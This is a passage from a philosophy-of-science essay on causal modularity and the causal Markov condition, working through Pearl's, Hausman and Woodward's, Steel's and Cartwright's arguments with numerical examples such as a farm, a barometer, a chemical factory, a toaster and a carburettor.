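5. The intervention has not disturbed the error terms, so they have the same distribution as before. T therefore has the same distribution as before.

On the farm, for example, the harvest (S) does not cause leaf growth (T). The group contains leaf growth and fertiliser. If the amount of fertiliser equals its own error term, U₀, then leaf growth is 2U₀ + U. Carting away half the crop replaces the harvest equation but does not change this expression.

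The proof establishes more than the variable-level requirement, because it shows that T has the same value in each individual case, as well as the same distribution over many cases. The proof also holds however the error terms are correlated with one another, provided that the intervention does not affect them or depend on them.

That proviso matters, as an example in *Causation and Manipulability* shows. An experimenter checks the atmospheric pressure before deciding where to put the barometer's needle. Suppose the experimenter pushes it down on 10 per cent of days, as before, but picks only days on which a storm is coming. Storms now coincide with pushes on 10 per cent of days instead of 2 per cent. Storms still depend on air pressure as before, so no equation has changed, but the variable-level formula fails. Woodward excludes such experiments by requiring that an intervention not be correlated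 with the other causes of the effect.

Loops cause a different problem. Suppose Ann goes to a party exactly when Bob does, and Bob goes exactly when Ann does. Both equations hold if both go, and also if both stay home. A change elsewhere could move them from one solution to the other without breaking either equation. Step 3 would then fail, because the error terms no longer determine a single value for T.

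### Why the variable-level requirement is not enough

The converse implication fails: a model can meet the variable-level requirement and still contain an equation that breaks. Imagine a machine with a lever X, which points right (+1) or left (−1) equally often, and a motor B, which turns clockwise (+1) or anticlockwise (−1). Inside the casing is a reversing switch A, which normally stands at +1. The true equation is

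B = A × X

A modeller who has never seen the switch move writes B = X instead and draws no arrow from A to B. This equation is always correct while the switch is in its normal position, even when someone sets the lever.

If someone sets A to −1, the motor turns anticlockwise when the lever points right and clockwise when it points left. The equation B = X is then wrong in every case, so the model fails the equation-level requirement. But the motor still turns clockwise half the time and anticlockwise half the time, so the distribution of B is unchanged, as required at the variable level when a model has no arrow from A to B. Setting the switch does not move the lever, and setting the motor moves neither the lever nor the switch, so the other pairs also satisfy the variable-level requirement and the model meets it.

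The probabilistic form of the equation-level requirement does detect the fault, because it applies to the distribution of B given its parent X. When the lever points right, the probability that the motor turns clockwise is 1 before the intervention and 0 after it. The variable-level requirement covers only the effect of an intervention on one variable on the distribution of one other variable, so it cannot detect a change in the joint distribution of two variables. In *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006), Steel traces a flaw in Hausman and Woodward's argument for the Markov condition partly to this reliance on pairs.

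Whether the model meets the equation-level requirement also depends on the range of values allowed for A. If the range contains only +1, the model meets the requirement, but only because it doesn't allow the switch to be flipped. A modeller could also leave A out and treat the switch's position as a background condition. In Evans and Shrapnel's terms, B = X would then be an invariant relation that is not stable when the background changes. Both choices restrict what the model is supposed to predict without changing the machine.

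The example depends on an exact balance. If the lever pointed right 70 per cent of the time, flipping the switch would reduce the share of clockwise turns from 70 per cent to 30, and the variable-level requirement would detect the fault. Experimenters often create such a balance on purpose, for instance by using equal numbers of positive and negative cases. They can avoid the problem by holding the lever in one position while they flip the switch. With the lever fixed at right, flipping the switch changes the motor from always turning clockwise to always turning anticlockwise.

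The fault is harder to detect for someone who cannot observe the lever. The lever then becomes part of the error term, the equation for the motor is B = U, and B has no parents in the model. Flipping the switch still reverses the motor in every case, but even the probabilistic form of the equation-level requirement is satisfied, because the observer can compare only the distribution of B. To detect the fault, the observer would have to repeat a case with the same value of U, once with the switch flipped and once without. Although a farmer cannot grow the same crop twice under identical conditions, a researcher can run a neural network twice on the same input, with and without an intervention, and compare individual activations.

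The farm provides another way for the converse to fail, and this one needs no balance. The two systems are members of a larger family. For any number k, the harvest equation

Z = (7 − 2k)X + kY + (3 − k)U + V

has the same solutions as before when the leaf equation holds. System one is the case k = 3, and system two is the case k = 0. Suppose once more that system one is true, and consider the model with k = 1, in which the harvest is 5X + Y + 2U + V. This model has the right arrows, from fertiliser to leaves and from both to the harvest, but the wrong numbers. With X = 1 and U and V at 0, it predicts that stripping the leaves will reduce the harvest from 7 to 5. The farmer gets 1.

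The equation-level requirement excludes every member of the family except k = 3. If an intervention moves leaf growth away from the value the leaf equation would have given it, every other member predicts the wrong harvest, and the error grows with the size of the change. The variable-level requirement excludes only k = 0. For every other value of k, the model has an arrow from leaves to harvest, so the leaves are already a cause in the model, and the requirement does not limit how much the harvest may change when someone strips them.

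## A common cause with two effects: from modularity to the causal Markov condition

Only an experiment could show which account of the farm was right, but economists and epidemiologists often have nothing but records. They rely on the causal Markov condition to infer causes from correlations. Under this condition, a variable is probabilistically independent of everything except its effects, given its parents. Hausman and Woodward defended the condition in 1999, although they were sceptical of some of its uses.

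### How a common cause screens off its effects

The simplest case has one cause and two effects, like the air pressure that governs both storms and the barometer. These invented records cover 1,000 days:

| Air pressure | Reading | Days | Days with a storm | Share with a storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 180 | 144 | 80% |
| Low | Normal | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Normal | Low | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Normal | Normal | 720 | 36 | 5% |

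A barometer helps predict storms for someone who can see only the barometer. Storms occurred on 148 of the 260 days with a low reading, or 57 per cent, but on only 52 of the other 740 days, or 7 per cent. Once someone knows the air pressure, the reading does not improve the prediction, because the chance of a storm is 80 per cent on low-pressure days and 5 per cent on the rest, whatever the barometer shows. Philosophers say that the pressure screens off the reading from the storm.

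Screening off can also be written as a multiplication. On low-pressure days the probability of a storm is 0.8 and the probability of a low reading is 0.9. If the two are independent given the pressure, they should occur together with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. They occur together on 144 of the 200 low-pressure days, which is the same proportion.

A cause that lies between two variables screens them off as well. Kitajima (北島), in *ベイジアンネットワーク、共通原因、そして因果的マルコフ条件*, a Japanese paper on the condition, imagines a building that catches fire on one day in ten years. The fire alarm goes off in 95 per cent of fires and 1 per cent of the time when there is no fire. A siren in someone's room sounds 99 per cent of the time when the alarm is on and 0.1 per cent of the time when it is off. Given the state of the alarm, the siren is independent of the fire, so these figures are enough to calculate the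 probability of a fire when the siren sounds, which is only 2.3 per cent.

In larger models the saving is greater. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Markov Condition* shows that, in a model without loops, the condition makes the joint probability of all the variables equal to the product of each variable's probability given its parents. The proof lists the variables with causes before effects and writes the probability of each one given all the earlier ones. The condition then lets us drop every earlier variable that is not a parent.

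Bareinboim, Brito and Pearl, in *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks*, use an example in which the season affects both rain and a lawn sprinkler, either of which can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The product is

P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

With four seasons and yes or no for everything else, a full table of joint probabilities needs 63 separate numbers. The product needs 17.

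A model that satisfies the condition in this way is called a Bayesian network. *Should Causal Models always be Markovian?* describes a medical system for interpreting the lumen, the channel inside a tubular organ. A version based on logic alone was right in 39 per cent of cases, and a Bayesian network raised the figure to over 90 per cent. This is good evidence that the condition is a useful approximation in one area of medicine, but it does not explain why the condition should hold or show whether it always does.

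### Pearl's route: independent error terms

Pearl derives the condition by assuming that a set of structural equations contains no loops and that its error terms are jointly independent, not just independent in pairs. In the barometer example, suppose the reading depends on air pressure and on friction in the needle, and storms depend on air pressure and on moisture in the air. Friction and moisture are the error terms.

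1. Take any variable X and call its error term U.
2. As the previous section showed, without loops every variable that X does not affect can be computed from error terms other than U. This includes X's parents.
3. U is independent of the other error terms taken together, so it is independent of everything computed from them.
4. Now fix X's parents. X varies only with U, and fixing the parents has not created any connection between U and the other variables that X does not affect. X is therefore independent of them.

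So once the pressure is fixed, the barometer's reading varies only with the friction, which is unrelated to storms. This would no longer hold if damp air made the needle stick. A needle stuck at a normal reading on a low-pressure day would then be a sign of moisture, and so of a storm. A modeller could restore the condition by adding moisture to the model as a parent of both the reading and the storm.

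The proof does not use modularity. Bareinboim and colleagues give the same two reasons for the condition: once its parents are fixed, a variable has only its own random variation left, and these variations are independent across variables. They then add modularity, an assumption they need to predict the results of interventions. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, also emphasizes independence. He explains the success of causal inference by laws that can be ordered from causes to effects, with independent inputs from outside.

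Anyone who relies on Pearl's theorem therefore has to defend the assumption that the error terms are independent. Hausman and Woodward hoped to derive the causal Markov condition from what it means to intervene.

### Hausman and Woodward's route: variation that acts like an intervention

Their argument has three premises.

1. If two variables are correlated, then one causes the other or they have a common cause.
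2. Once X's parents are fixed, whatever variation X still has comes from causes outside the model and acts like an intervention on X.
3. By the variable-level requirement, intervening on X does not change the probability distribution of anything that X does not cause.

The second and third premises together imply that X is independent, given its parents, of any variable it does not cause. If X has no parents, the first premise gives the same result, because a variable correlated with X but not caused by it would have to cause X or share a cause with it, and X would then have a parent.

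With the pressure fixed, for example, friction still moves the barometer's needle slightly. If this movement is equivalent to someone moving the needle by hand, and barometers do not cause storms, then it cannot be correlated with storms.

The first premise is plausible but open to dispute. If a child's height and the price of bread both rise for ten years, they are correlated over that period, although neither affects the other and nothing obvious affects both. A defender can reply that a shared trend in one stretch of history is not a probabilistic dependence, or can treat the passage of time as a common cause. Woodward had himself doubted, in 1997, that every correlation has a causal explanation. The premise also has to cover common causes that the modeller has left out. If the model contains only readings and storms, the two are correlated and neither has a parent, so the condition fails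 simply because the model omits their common cause. The argument can therefore support the condition only for models that include every common cause of their variables.

The third premise needs little further defence in a modular system, because it follows from the equation-level requirement, as shown in the previous section. That derivation assumes that the system has no loops and that the intervention does not disturb the error terms.

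Most of the difficulty is in the second premise. Friction resembles an intervention on the needle only if it meets Woodward's conditions on an intervention variable, which rule out any correlation with the causes of storms. Assuming that every error term meets such conditions is very close to assuming, as Pearl does, that the error terms are independent. Hausman and Woodward can use their first premise to argue that if friction and moisture were correlated, some causal link would connect them, and a complete model would include it. This argument makes the second premise more credible, but it relies on the principle about correlations, not on modularity.

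### Steel's objections

Daniel Steel, in his 2006 comment, objected that the argument's conclusion is weaker than the Markov condition. The argument shows at most that X is independent of each variable it does not cause, taken one at a time, whereas the condition requires X to be independent of all of them taken together. Kitajima traces the confusion to the 1999 paper, which gives the full condition on one page and the form for pairs on the next, under the same name.

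Steel's counterexample has three variables, A, B and C, each with two possible values. There are no arrows between them. Written as 160 cases, the probabilities are:

| A | B | Cases with C = 1 | Cases with C = 2 | Share with C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 27 | 15.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 28 | 41.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 15 | 17 | 46.9% |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 38 | 20.8% |

C is 1 in 50 of the 160 cases, or 31.25 per cent. Learning A alone leaves this figure unchanged, since C is 1 in 25 of the 80 cases with A = 1 and in 25 of the 80 with A = 2. Learning B alone also leaves it unchanged, with 20 cases out of 64 and 30 out of 96. A and B are also independent. No two of the variables are correlated, so the first premise is not violated. But someone who learns both A and B learns a good deal about C, so the Markov condition fails. The machine with a reversing switch in the previous section is a more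 extreme example if someone flips the switch at random. Any two of the lever, switch and motor are then independent, but knowing any two is enough to work out the third.

Three variables with no causes or effects make an odd model, so Kitajima adds a fourth, D, which is a parent of all three. For each value of D, A, B and C have the probabilities in the table. Given D, any two of them are independent, as Hausman and Woodward's conclusion requires, but C still depends on A and B together, so the Markov condition fails again, now in an ordinary model of a common cause.

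The obvious repair is to state the argument for groups of variables. Kitajima proves that the Markov condition is equivalent to two claims taken together. The first claim, which is the argument's first premise stated for groups, is that if two groups are correlated, some member of one causes a member of the other or shares a cause with it. The second is that a variable with parents is independent, given those parents, of the set of all variables it does not affect.

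Kitajima also offers a theorem that would simplify the repair, but it is mistaken. It says that the first premise can stay in its form for pairs as long as every variable in the model is joined by an arrow to at least one other. Take A, B and C with the probabilities in the table, and give each an effect of its own, such as a slightly unreliable gauge that displays its value. Every variable is now joined to another. The only correlated pairs are each variable and its own gauge, and a gauge is independent of everything else given the variable it displays. Both assumptions of the theorem therefore hold, but A and B together still carry information about C. The proof fails because it removes one variable at a time, and removing a gauge can leave a variable with no arrows. Both claims therefore have to cover groups.

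Steel's other objection is that the argument is invalid even for its weaker conclusion, partly because of the restriction to pairs and partly because of the kind of intervention that the variable-level requirement covers. Such an intervention breaks the arrows into X, whereas an error term acts alongside X's parents. Pushing the needle by hand, for example, overrides the friction as well as the pressure. An experimenter who does this and finds no effect on storms has therefore learned nothing about whether friction is correlated with storms, and the Markov condition depends on whether it is.

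Steel allowed that a reformulated version of modularity would make the argument valid, but he doubted that it would offer much new insight into the basis of the causal Markov condition. His doubt seems justified, because a version that covers error terms and groups of variables has to imply that X's error term is independent of everything X does not cause, and Pearl's proof requires little more. There is also a shorter argument that does not use modularity. If the first premise holds for groups and the model includes every common cause, the error terms must be independent, and the Markov condition then follows from Pearl's theorem.

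### Cartwright's chemical factory

Cartwright's best-known counterexample is a factory whose process yields a chemical with probability 0.8. Whenever the process yields the chemical it also yields a pollutant, and when it fails it yields neither. The process is the only common cause of the two, and neither causes the other. Given that the process is running, the probabilities are as follows:

| Outcome of a run | In the factory | If the process screened off |
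|---|---|---|
| Chemical and pollutant | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Chemical only | 0 | 0.16 |
| Pollutant only | 0 | 0.16 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The figures are correct. The chemical and the pollutant each have probability 0.8, so independence would require a joint probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, but the actual one is 0.8. If each has probability p, the joint probability is p and independence would require p², which equals p only if p is 0 or 1. A cause that always or never produces its effects therefore screens them off trivially, so a counterexample of this kind needs a cause that produces its effects with a probability between 0 and 1.

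The factory can still be modular. Suppose that engineers install a filter that removes the pollutant from every run after the reaction. The process still yields the chemical 80 per cent of the time, so the variable-level requirement holds. The probabilistic form of the equation-level requirement also holds, because the probability of the chemical given the process is 0.8 with or without the filter. Without the filter, a run that produces no pollutant never produces the chemical. This violates the Markov condition but not modularity, which concerns runs in which someone has removed the pollutant rather than runs in which it happens to be absent.

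This example also casts doubt on the premise that leftover variation acts like an intervention. When the process is running, whether the pollutant appears is still a matter of chance, but it appears exactly when the chemical does. If this variation acted like an intervention, the chemical would appear in 80 per cent of the runs without pollutant, as it does with the filter.

A shared error term for the chemical and the pollutant would save the Markov condition if it stood for a common cause missing from the model, such as the temperature in the vessel. If the process is truly indeterministic, no such cause exists, and the error term only records what happened. Steel argued in 2005 that Pearl's result for independent error terms extends from deterministic systems to indeterministic ones. *Is Determinism More Favorable than Indeterminism for the Causal Markov Condition?* (2022) replies that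 accepting this claim requires abandoning the standard terminology of causal modelling. It finds more value in Steel's realist view that error terms stand for something in the world.

### The exchange of 2004 and 2006

Cartwright objected to the 1999 paper in a commentary, later reprinted as *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition and any link between the two* (Cartwright 2009). In their restatement, Hausman and Woodward conceded that she had exposed gaps in their argument, and they reconstructed it. They also questioned her claim that the Markov condition typically fails when a process has indeterministic by-products.

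They would have good grounds for doubt about a real factory. The temperature might vary from run to run, or the catalyst might sometimes be contaminated. Even without such a cause, a chemist would probably add an intermediate event, the reaction itself. The process would start the reaction with probability 0.8, and the reaction would always yield both substances. Given the reaction, each substance has probability 1 and the joint probability is 1 × 1, so the reaction screens off one from the other. To rule out all such descriptions, Cartwright has to stipulate that chance operates at the scale of a factory and that nothing comes between the process and its two products. She can stipulate this in a thought experiment, but the thought experiment is then poor evidence about actual factories.

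Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition*, replied more generally that anyone who thinks of causes as means of manipulation expects correlations not to arise spontaneously, and expects dependence without interventions to be connected with dependence under them. A violation of the Markov condition would go against both expectations. In the factory, the chemical and the pollutant are perfectly correlated while the process runs undisturbed, but the correlation vanishes when engineers control the pollutant. Normally we would infer that a common cause explains the original correlation. Cartwright agrees that the process is a common cause, and denies only that a common cause has to produce each effect through a separate chance event. On her view the correlation is not spontaneous, because the process produces the two together. The reply therefore shows that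 violations would be surprising, but it does not refute someone who already accepts causes that act in this way.

Cartwright notes in a footnote to *Modularity* that many people who believe in modularity also defend the Markov condition by claiming that the world is deterministic throughout. Determinism does rule out the factory counterexample, but it is a much stronger claim than modularity, and anyone who relies on it cannot claim that the Markov condition follows from modularity alone.

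Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, raised three objections to the restatement. One is that the crucial premise is only that if intervening on X changes the distribution of Y, then X causes Y. It does not require that causes can be used to manipulate their effects. The premise holds even for the fertiliser whose harm exactly cancels its benefit, though a farmer cannot use that fertiliser to change the harvest. The premise thus leaves out much of the idea that Hausman and Woodward meant to connect with the Markov condition.

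She also holds that the proof is invalid, as Steel did in the same issue of the journal. Her remaining objection is that a system can easily have the kind of testability Hausman and Woodward want without satisfying the Markov condition. The condition fails in the factory, but the filter is still a perfectly good experiment and leads to the correct conclusion that the pollutant does not cause the chemical.

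### Decay and entanglement

Quantum physics offers a counterexample that is harder to explain away. Suppose an unstable particle at rest breaks into two equal pieces. Momentum is conserved, so the pieces must fly off in opposite directions. For simplicity, suppose they can separate only along a north–south line or an east–west line, each with probability ½. Both pieces always leave along the same line, so the probability that both leave along the north–south line is ½. If the unstable particle screened off one piece's direction from the other's, that probability would be ½ × ½ = ¼.

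Schurz (2017), in *Interactive Causes*, extracts three independent principles from the Markov condition. One is that common causes screen off their effects, and he treats indeterministic decay as the major counterexample to it. He calls a common cause that violates this principle interactive, and he revises the Markov condition to allow such causes. He also shows that some models with interactive causes have no faithful equivalent without them, so a modeller cannot always eliminate an interactive cause by redescribing the system.

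How serious the counterexample is depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Before the two pieces separate, they are in an entangled state, a joint state that cannot be split into a separate state for each piece. According to collapse theories, this state is a complete description and at some point changes at random into one of the possible results, so there is no further variable like the temperature in the factory. Other interpretations are deterministic. The de Broglie–Bohm theory gives every particle a definite position that helps determine the result, and on the many-worlds interpretation every result occurs, in different branches. In a deterministic theory, the complete causes trivially screen off the results from each other, and the apparent violation comes from the observer's limited information.

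In 1999, Hausman and Woodward offered two ways to save the causal Markov condition for entangled particles under the collapse view. The first treats the two measurement results as a single event, on the grounds that nobody can intervene on one without acting directly on the other. With only one variable, there is no correlation for a common cause to screen off.

Whether this reason is correct depends on what counts as a result. A single collapse produces both particles' new states, so at that instant nobody can set one without affecting the other. A moment later, an experimenter can reverse one particle's spin with a magnetic field without changing the distant particle. The experimenter can also move the pointers on the two detectors separately. Similarly, a filter in the factory controls whether the pollutant is present at the end of the run, but not whether the reaction produces it.

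Hausman and Woodward could accept this and apply their proposal only to the instant of collapse. The single event would then be a common cause of the later states and would screen them off. But this requires a variable that combines the states of two particles, which may be very far apart and which quantum mechanics describes by separate states after the collapse. It also makes the correlation that seemed to need an explanation part of that variable's definition. Someone who already regards separate intervention as the test of distinctness may find this acceptable, but to anyone else it will look like a way of protecting the test.

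Their other suggestion accepts that the results are distinct but connects them by a relation that is not causal. Such a relation is hard to find in the physics. Conservation laws are natural candidates, since conservation of momentum explains why the unstable particle's pieces must move in opposite directions, but measurement can produce a perfect correlation without conserving anything relevant. In one common entangled state, the spins of two particles measured along a certain line are either both up or both down, with equal probability. Their total spin along that line averages zero before the measurement and is never zero after it. Because the collapse changes this average, conservation of spin cannot connect the two results.

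If a collapse theory is true, there is a good case that some common causes do not screen off their effects. That does not show that such causes occur in factories, medicine or economics. It also leaves open whether the problem is the Markov condition or the treatment of entangled particles as an ordinary causal system.

### What modularity adds to the Markov condition

The Markov condition can also hold in a model that is not modular. Bareinboim and colleagues consider two variables, fire and smoke. A model with an arrow from fire to smoke and one with an arrow from smoke to fire fit any set of records equally well. In either model, the only variable apart from the effect is its parent, so the Markov condition excludes nothing. The second model is still wrong, because filling a room from a smoke machine does not start a fire. For that model to be modular, the probability of fire given smoke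 would have to stay the same when someone produces the smoke deliberately, but it drops sharply.

Bareinboim and colleagues therefore list the two requirements separately when they define a causal Bayesian network. The Markov condition must hold in the original distribution and in the distribution after every intervention. Modularity must hold for every variable, in the probabilistic form given earlier. They prove that these requirements together are equivalent to a simple rule for predicting the effects of interventions. The rule starts with the product of probabilities for the undisturbed system, deletes the factor for each variable that someone has set, and keeps the other factors unchanged. If someone turns the sprinkler on, we delete P(sprinkler | season) and set the sprinkler to "on" in the factor for the wet pavement, while the seasons and the rain keep their old probabilities.

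Modularity justifies leaving the remaining factors alone, and this step is sound in the factory. Multiplying them relies on the Markov condition, and that step is unsound there. An operator who switches on the process and applies the rule will correctly predict the chemical in 80 per cent of runs and the pollutant in 80 per cent, but will also predict 16 clean batches in every hundred runs, when the factory will produce none.

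## A toaster and a carburettor: devices whose parts cannot be varied separately

Deleting one factor and keeping the rest assumes that someone could set one variable without disturbing the mechanisms behind the others. Cartwright denies that this is always possible in a causal system. Her examples are mostly ordinary machines whose parts fit together so tightly that nobody can move one alone.

She distinguishes two ideas of modularity. The first requires only that another system could exist with one law changed. She accepts that laws could be different, because she thinks they arise from stable arrangements of parts, which could be arranged differently. But she sees no reason why an arrangement that changes just the one law must always be possible. She mainly criticizes the second idea, the own-cause version, which says that each effect has a cause of its own that can move it through its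 whole range.

Experiments are easy in a system with such causes if the causes vary independently. On the farm, an extra unit of sunlight adds one unit of leaf growth and 3 units of harvest, so someone who varied only the sunlight could read off the coefficient 3. Cartwright proves that, under some general assumptions, this method gives the right answers in any linear, deterministic system of this kind. She calls such systems "epistemically convenient" and thinks that many causal systems are nothing like them.

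### The toaster

In Cartwright's toaster, a sensor expands with the heat until it touches a trip plate. The contact completes a circuit, an electromagnet attracts a catch, and the catch releases a lever. The lever pushes the toast rack open and also breaks the circuit. From the moment of contact, two equations describe the last step:

Rack = Lever

Circuit = 1 − Lever

Lever is 0 until the catch releases it and 1 afterwards. Rack is 1 once the rack has moved, and Circuit is 1 while the circuit is closed.

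Cartwright says that the movement of the toaster's lever causes the movement of its rack. But the two are bolted together, so the rack has to move with the lever, and nothing in the working toaster moves the rack alone. If she is right that the lever's movement causes the rack's, an effect does not need a separate cause that can change it alone.

Cartwright reports Hausman's argument that the cause we name is rarely the complete cause, which also includes helping factors and the absence of disturbing ones. The lever both moves the rack and breaks the circuit, but the other factors that these two effects depend on will not all be the same.

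Cartwright objects that the own-cause version needs a factor that adds or subtracts a controllable amount, but disturbing factors often destroy the relation between cause and effect. The toaster's bolts add to the problem, because crumbs that jammed the rack would also hold back the lever, and the circuit would stay closed.

The bolts are the obvious helping factor, since the rack depends on them and the circuit does not. Cartwright refuses to count them as a cause within the system because, she says, the law relating levers to racks holds only for toasters of this design, and the bolts are part of the design. She also asks how the bolts could vary. Toasters that match the design always have them, so there is no variation to learn from. Some toasters from a factory will lack them, but the faults may not be independent, since a careless worker who forgets the bolts may also misplace the trip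 plate.

These are good reasons not to rely on the bolts as a source of natural variation, but they matter less to an experimenter, who can remove the bolts and clamp the rack shut. The lever still springs forward and breaks the circuit. The experimenter has replaced Rack = Lever with Rack = 0 and left the other equation alone, so the toaster meets the equation-level requirement. It no longer ejects toast, but any intervention that sets a variable disconnects that variable from its usual causes. Cartwright could reply, correctly, that this is now a different system, but her first idea of modularity requires only that such a system exist. The toaster is therefore a counterexample only to the own-cause version.

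Pushing the rack of an intact toaster would be a cruder and misleading experiment, because the push also moves the lever and breaks the circuit. The push is not an intervention on the rack alone, since the rack and lever are parts of a single rigid body and the hand moves both equally directly. If it were, these effects would violate the variable-level requirement, because the model has no arrow from the rack to anything else.

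Cartwright's own conclusion also makes it hard for her to rule out the bolts as causes altogether. She calls causality a loose cluster concept and accepts that the same factor can be a cause for one purpose and not for another. A repairer who wants to know why the toast stays down will surely count a missing bolt as a possible cause.

### The carburettor

Cartwright's other well-known machine is the carburettor, which mixes air and fuel in older petrol engines. The geometry of one chamber helps to fix several relations, whereas Pearl's circuit diagram had a separate gate for each. An engineer who reshapes the chamber to alter one relation therefore alters the others.

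A simplified version with invented numbers shows the difficulty. The engine sucks air through a narrow throat. Making the throat narrower lets less air through, but the air moves faster for its quantity and so draws in more fuel per unit of air:

Air = Width × Suction

Fuel = Air ÷ Width

With a width of 2 and a suction of 10, the carburettor delivers 20 units of air and 10 of fuel. An engineer who wants twice as much fuel and looks only at the second equation would halve the width. But this also changes the first relation, so the engine gets 10 units of each. If the two relations were independent, it would get 20 units of each.

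Reshaping the throat does not violate the equation-level requirement, because it changes a constant that appears in both equations and does not set a variable in the model. To set the air, someone could partly close a throttle plate on the engine's side of the throat. If this cuts the air to 10 while the width is still 2, the fuel falls to 5, as the second equation predicts. To set the fuel, someone could plug the nozzle and drip fuel in by hand, which would leave the air equation unchanged. Each variable therefore has at least one clean intervention, which is enough to meet the equation-level requirement. The variable-level requirement also holds, since fuel does not cause air in this model and dripping in more fuel does not change the air flow.

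The carburettor does violate a stricter requirement, that an engineer can change how one part responds without changing how another does. A neural network that uses the same weight in two places has a similar coupling. Whether the carburettor fails this requirement depends on which features the engineer may alter. Many real carburettors have a removable jet, a small fitting with a hole that meters the fuel, and a larger jet gives more fuel for the same air. The example works best for relations that depend only on the shape of the chamber.

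Engineers have reason to accept such couplings, because a chamber that does three jobs is smaller and cheaper than three separate parts. So we have no reason to expect them to be rare in devices designed to be small or cheap.

### Sealed devices and supposed interventions

An experimenter could open the toaster, but Cartwright also imagines a deterministic device sealed inside a cover. The device works only in a vacuum, and nobody can penetrate the cover to affect one part without affecting all of them. If causation required modularity, she argues, either such a device would be impossible to build or whatever went on inside it would not be causation. She finds both answers odd. The parts could pass energy to one another and satisfy every other usual test for causes. She adds that the requirement would seem to make it impossible to build a bomb that nobody can defuse.

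The strength of this argument depends on the sense in which an intervention must be possible. Woodward's *Causation and Manipulability* distinguishes setting interventions, which we may simply suppose, from "possibility constrained" ones, which must be possible in a sense the theory has to specify.

Woodward's example is the moon, whose gravity causes the tides. An experimenter who moved the moon by bringing up another massive body would also change the tides directly, since that body has its own gravity. Perhaps every physical process that could move the moon has a side effect like this. Newton's theory still determines how the tides would change if only the moon's pull changed, and Woodward thinks this is enough to make the causal claim true. He counts an intervention as possible if we can describe it coherently and work out its result from well-grounded science, even if no physical process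 could carry it out.

Some interventions fail even this test. We can write an equation that correctly predicts whether an animal has cold or warm blood from a variable that is 0 for a lizard and 1 for a kitten. But we have no coherent idea of what it would be to change the same animal from a lizard into a kitten, so on the constrained view being a kitten is not a cause of warm blood. The genes and chemical pathways that control body temperature are better candidates.

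The sealed device is more like the moon than the kitten. If its parts are springs and gears that engineers have studied elsewhere, we can use mechanics to work out what would happen if one gear stopped and the others were left alone. In that case, the device meets the equation-level and variable-level requirements under both supposed interventions and those that are possible in Woodward's sense.

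If only physically achievable interventions count, the sealed device satisfies the variable-level requirement but violates the equation-level one. The variable-level requirement concerns only what happens if someone intervenes on a part, so a part on which nobody can intervene satisfies it automatically. The equation-level requirement is that interventions can set each variable to any value in some range, and the sealed device does not allow this.

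Woodward's answer is limited because an engineer who calculates what would happen if one gear stopped has already assumed that the other gears would behave as they do elsewhere. That assumption is safe for gears. But if the parts behaved normally only inside this particular cover, nobody would have independent grounds for the calculation, and calling the intervention "possible" would add nothing to what we know. Supposing a change is also less useful for the carburettor's constants. If we suppose that the throat draws more fuel from the same air, we still have to say whether its shape or its jet has changed, since that determines what happens to the air.

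### From a convenient test to a condition of truth

Cartwright next argues that experimenters often manage without a clean intervention. She points out that researchers dealing with the placebo effect usually rely on a dummy pill to balance the effect of expectation, rather than look for a way to give the drug without raising any hopes.

Suppose that 40 per cent of patients recover without treatment, 52 per cent with a dummy pill and 60 per cent with the drug. Giving patients the drug adds 20 percentage points, of which 12 come from expectation and 8 from the drug's chemistry, if the two effects add. In Cartwright's general formula for linear systems, the total change in the outcome, per unit of change in the cause under test, equals the effect of that cause plus a term A for everything that reaches the outcome by other routes, here the 12 points from expectation. A clean intervention is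 the special case in which A is 0, but an experimenter has to know or assume the value of A in every case, including that one.

She is right that a known side effect need not stop anyone from learning about a cause. But the placebo is a weaker example of an unmodular system than she suggests. If the trial hides the assignment, the dummy pill makes expectation the same in both groups, and balancing this side effect gives the researchers a clean intervention on the active ingredient. The balance is lost if patients in the drug group notice the drug's side effects and guess which pill they have.

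Advocates of modularity think that causation itself requires separate variation. Cartwright credits the philosopher Arthur Fine with one explanation, that they confuse what makes a causal claim true with what would make it easy to test. Randomized experiments are simple in modular systems, but a claim about some other system is not false or meaningless just because the simple experiment is unavailable there.

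Cartwright gives a similar answer to an argument from practical use. Hausman wrote that people need a notion of causation because they are "actors, not just spectators" and have to know what their interventions will do. Cartwright replies that actors can use a cause that has side effects, as long as they know how large those effects are. A doctor who wants patients to recover can give them the drug and expect the full 20 points.

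Cartwright also thinks that whether the lever causes the rack to move should depend only on how levers and racks are related. If the requirement were part of what causation is, the answer would also depend on how the lever comes to move. She finds it more reasonable to say that people may have acquired the concept of cause by making things happen, without supposing that every cause must be something a person could use to bring something about.

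Woodward replies that the charge of turning a test into a truth condition does not apply to his theory. He accepts that purely observational data can confirm causal claims, and he does not say that such claims make sense only where someone can perform the experiment. On his view, the data confirm a claim about what would happen under an intervention.

This refutes the crude version of Fine's diagnosis, but Woodward still gives the result of one kind of test, real or imagined, a special role in what a causal claim means. He agrees that his theory relies on a single criterion. He asks critics for realistic cases in which it conflicts with another criterion and gives a worse result, and he finds no uncontroversial ones in Cartwright's work. The conflicts that do arise are not a problem for him. For example, a gardener's failure to water a plant causes its death by Woodward's criterion, because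 watering would have saved it. Under theories that require a transfer of energy or momentum, the failure is not a cause, because no such process connects the gardener to the plant.

According to Cartwright, Pearl defended modularity on different grounds in a seminar in 2000, claiming that counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened, are ambiguous without it. Suppose someone asks whether the toaster's circuit would have stayed closed if the rack had not moved. The answer is yes if we infer that the lever would not have moved either, but no if we replace only the equation for the rack, because the lever would still have moved and broken the circuit.

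Cartwright replies that any rule for evaluating counterfactuals removes the ambiguity, including one that always traces the change back to the lever. That rule is sensible for someone who finds the toast still down and wonders about the circuit. She concedes that it is unsuitable for identifying causes, since it would make the rack's movement look like a cause of the break in the circuit. Pearl's rule identifies causes better. In her view, however, his success in modular systems shows only that other systems need other methods, not that they have no causes.

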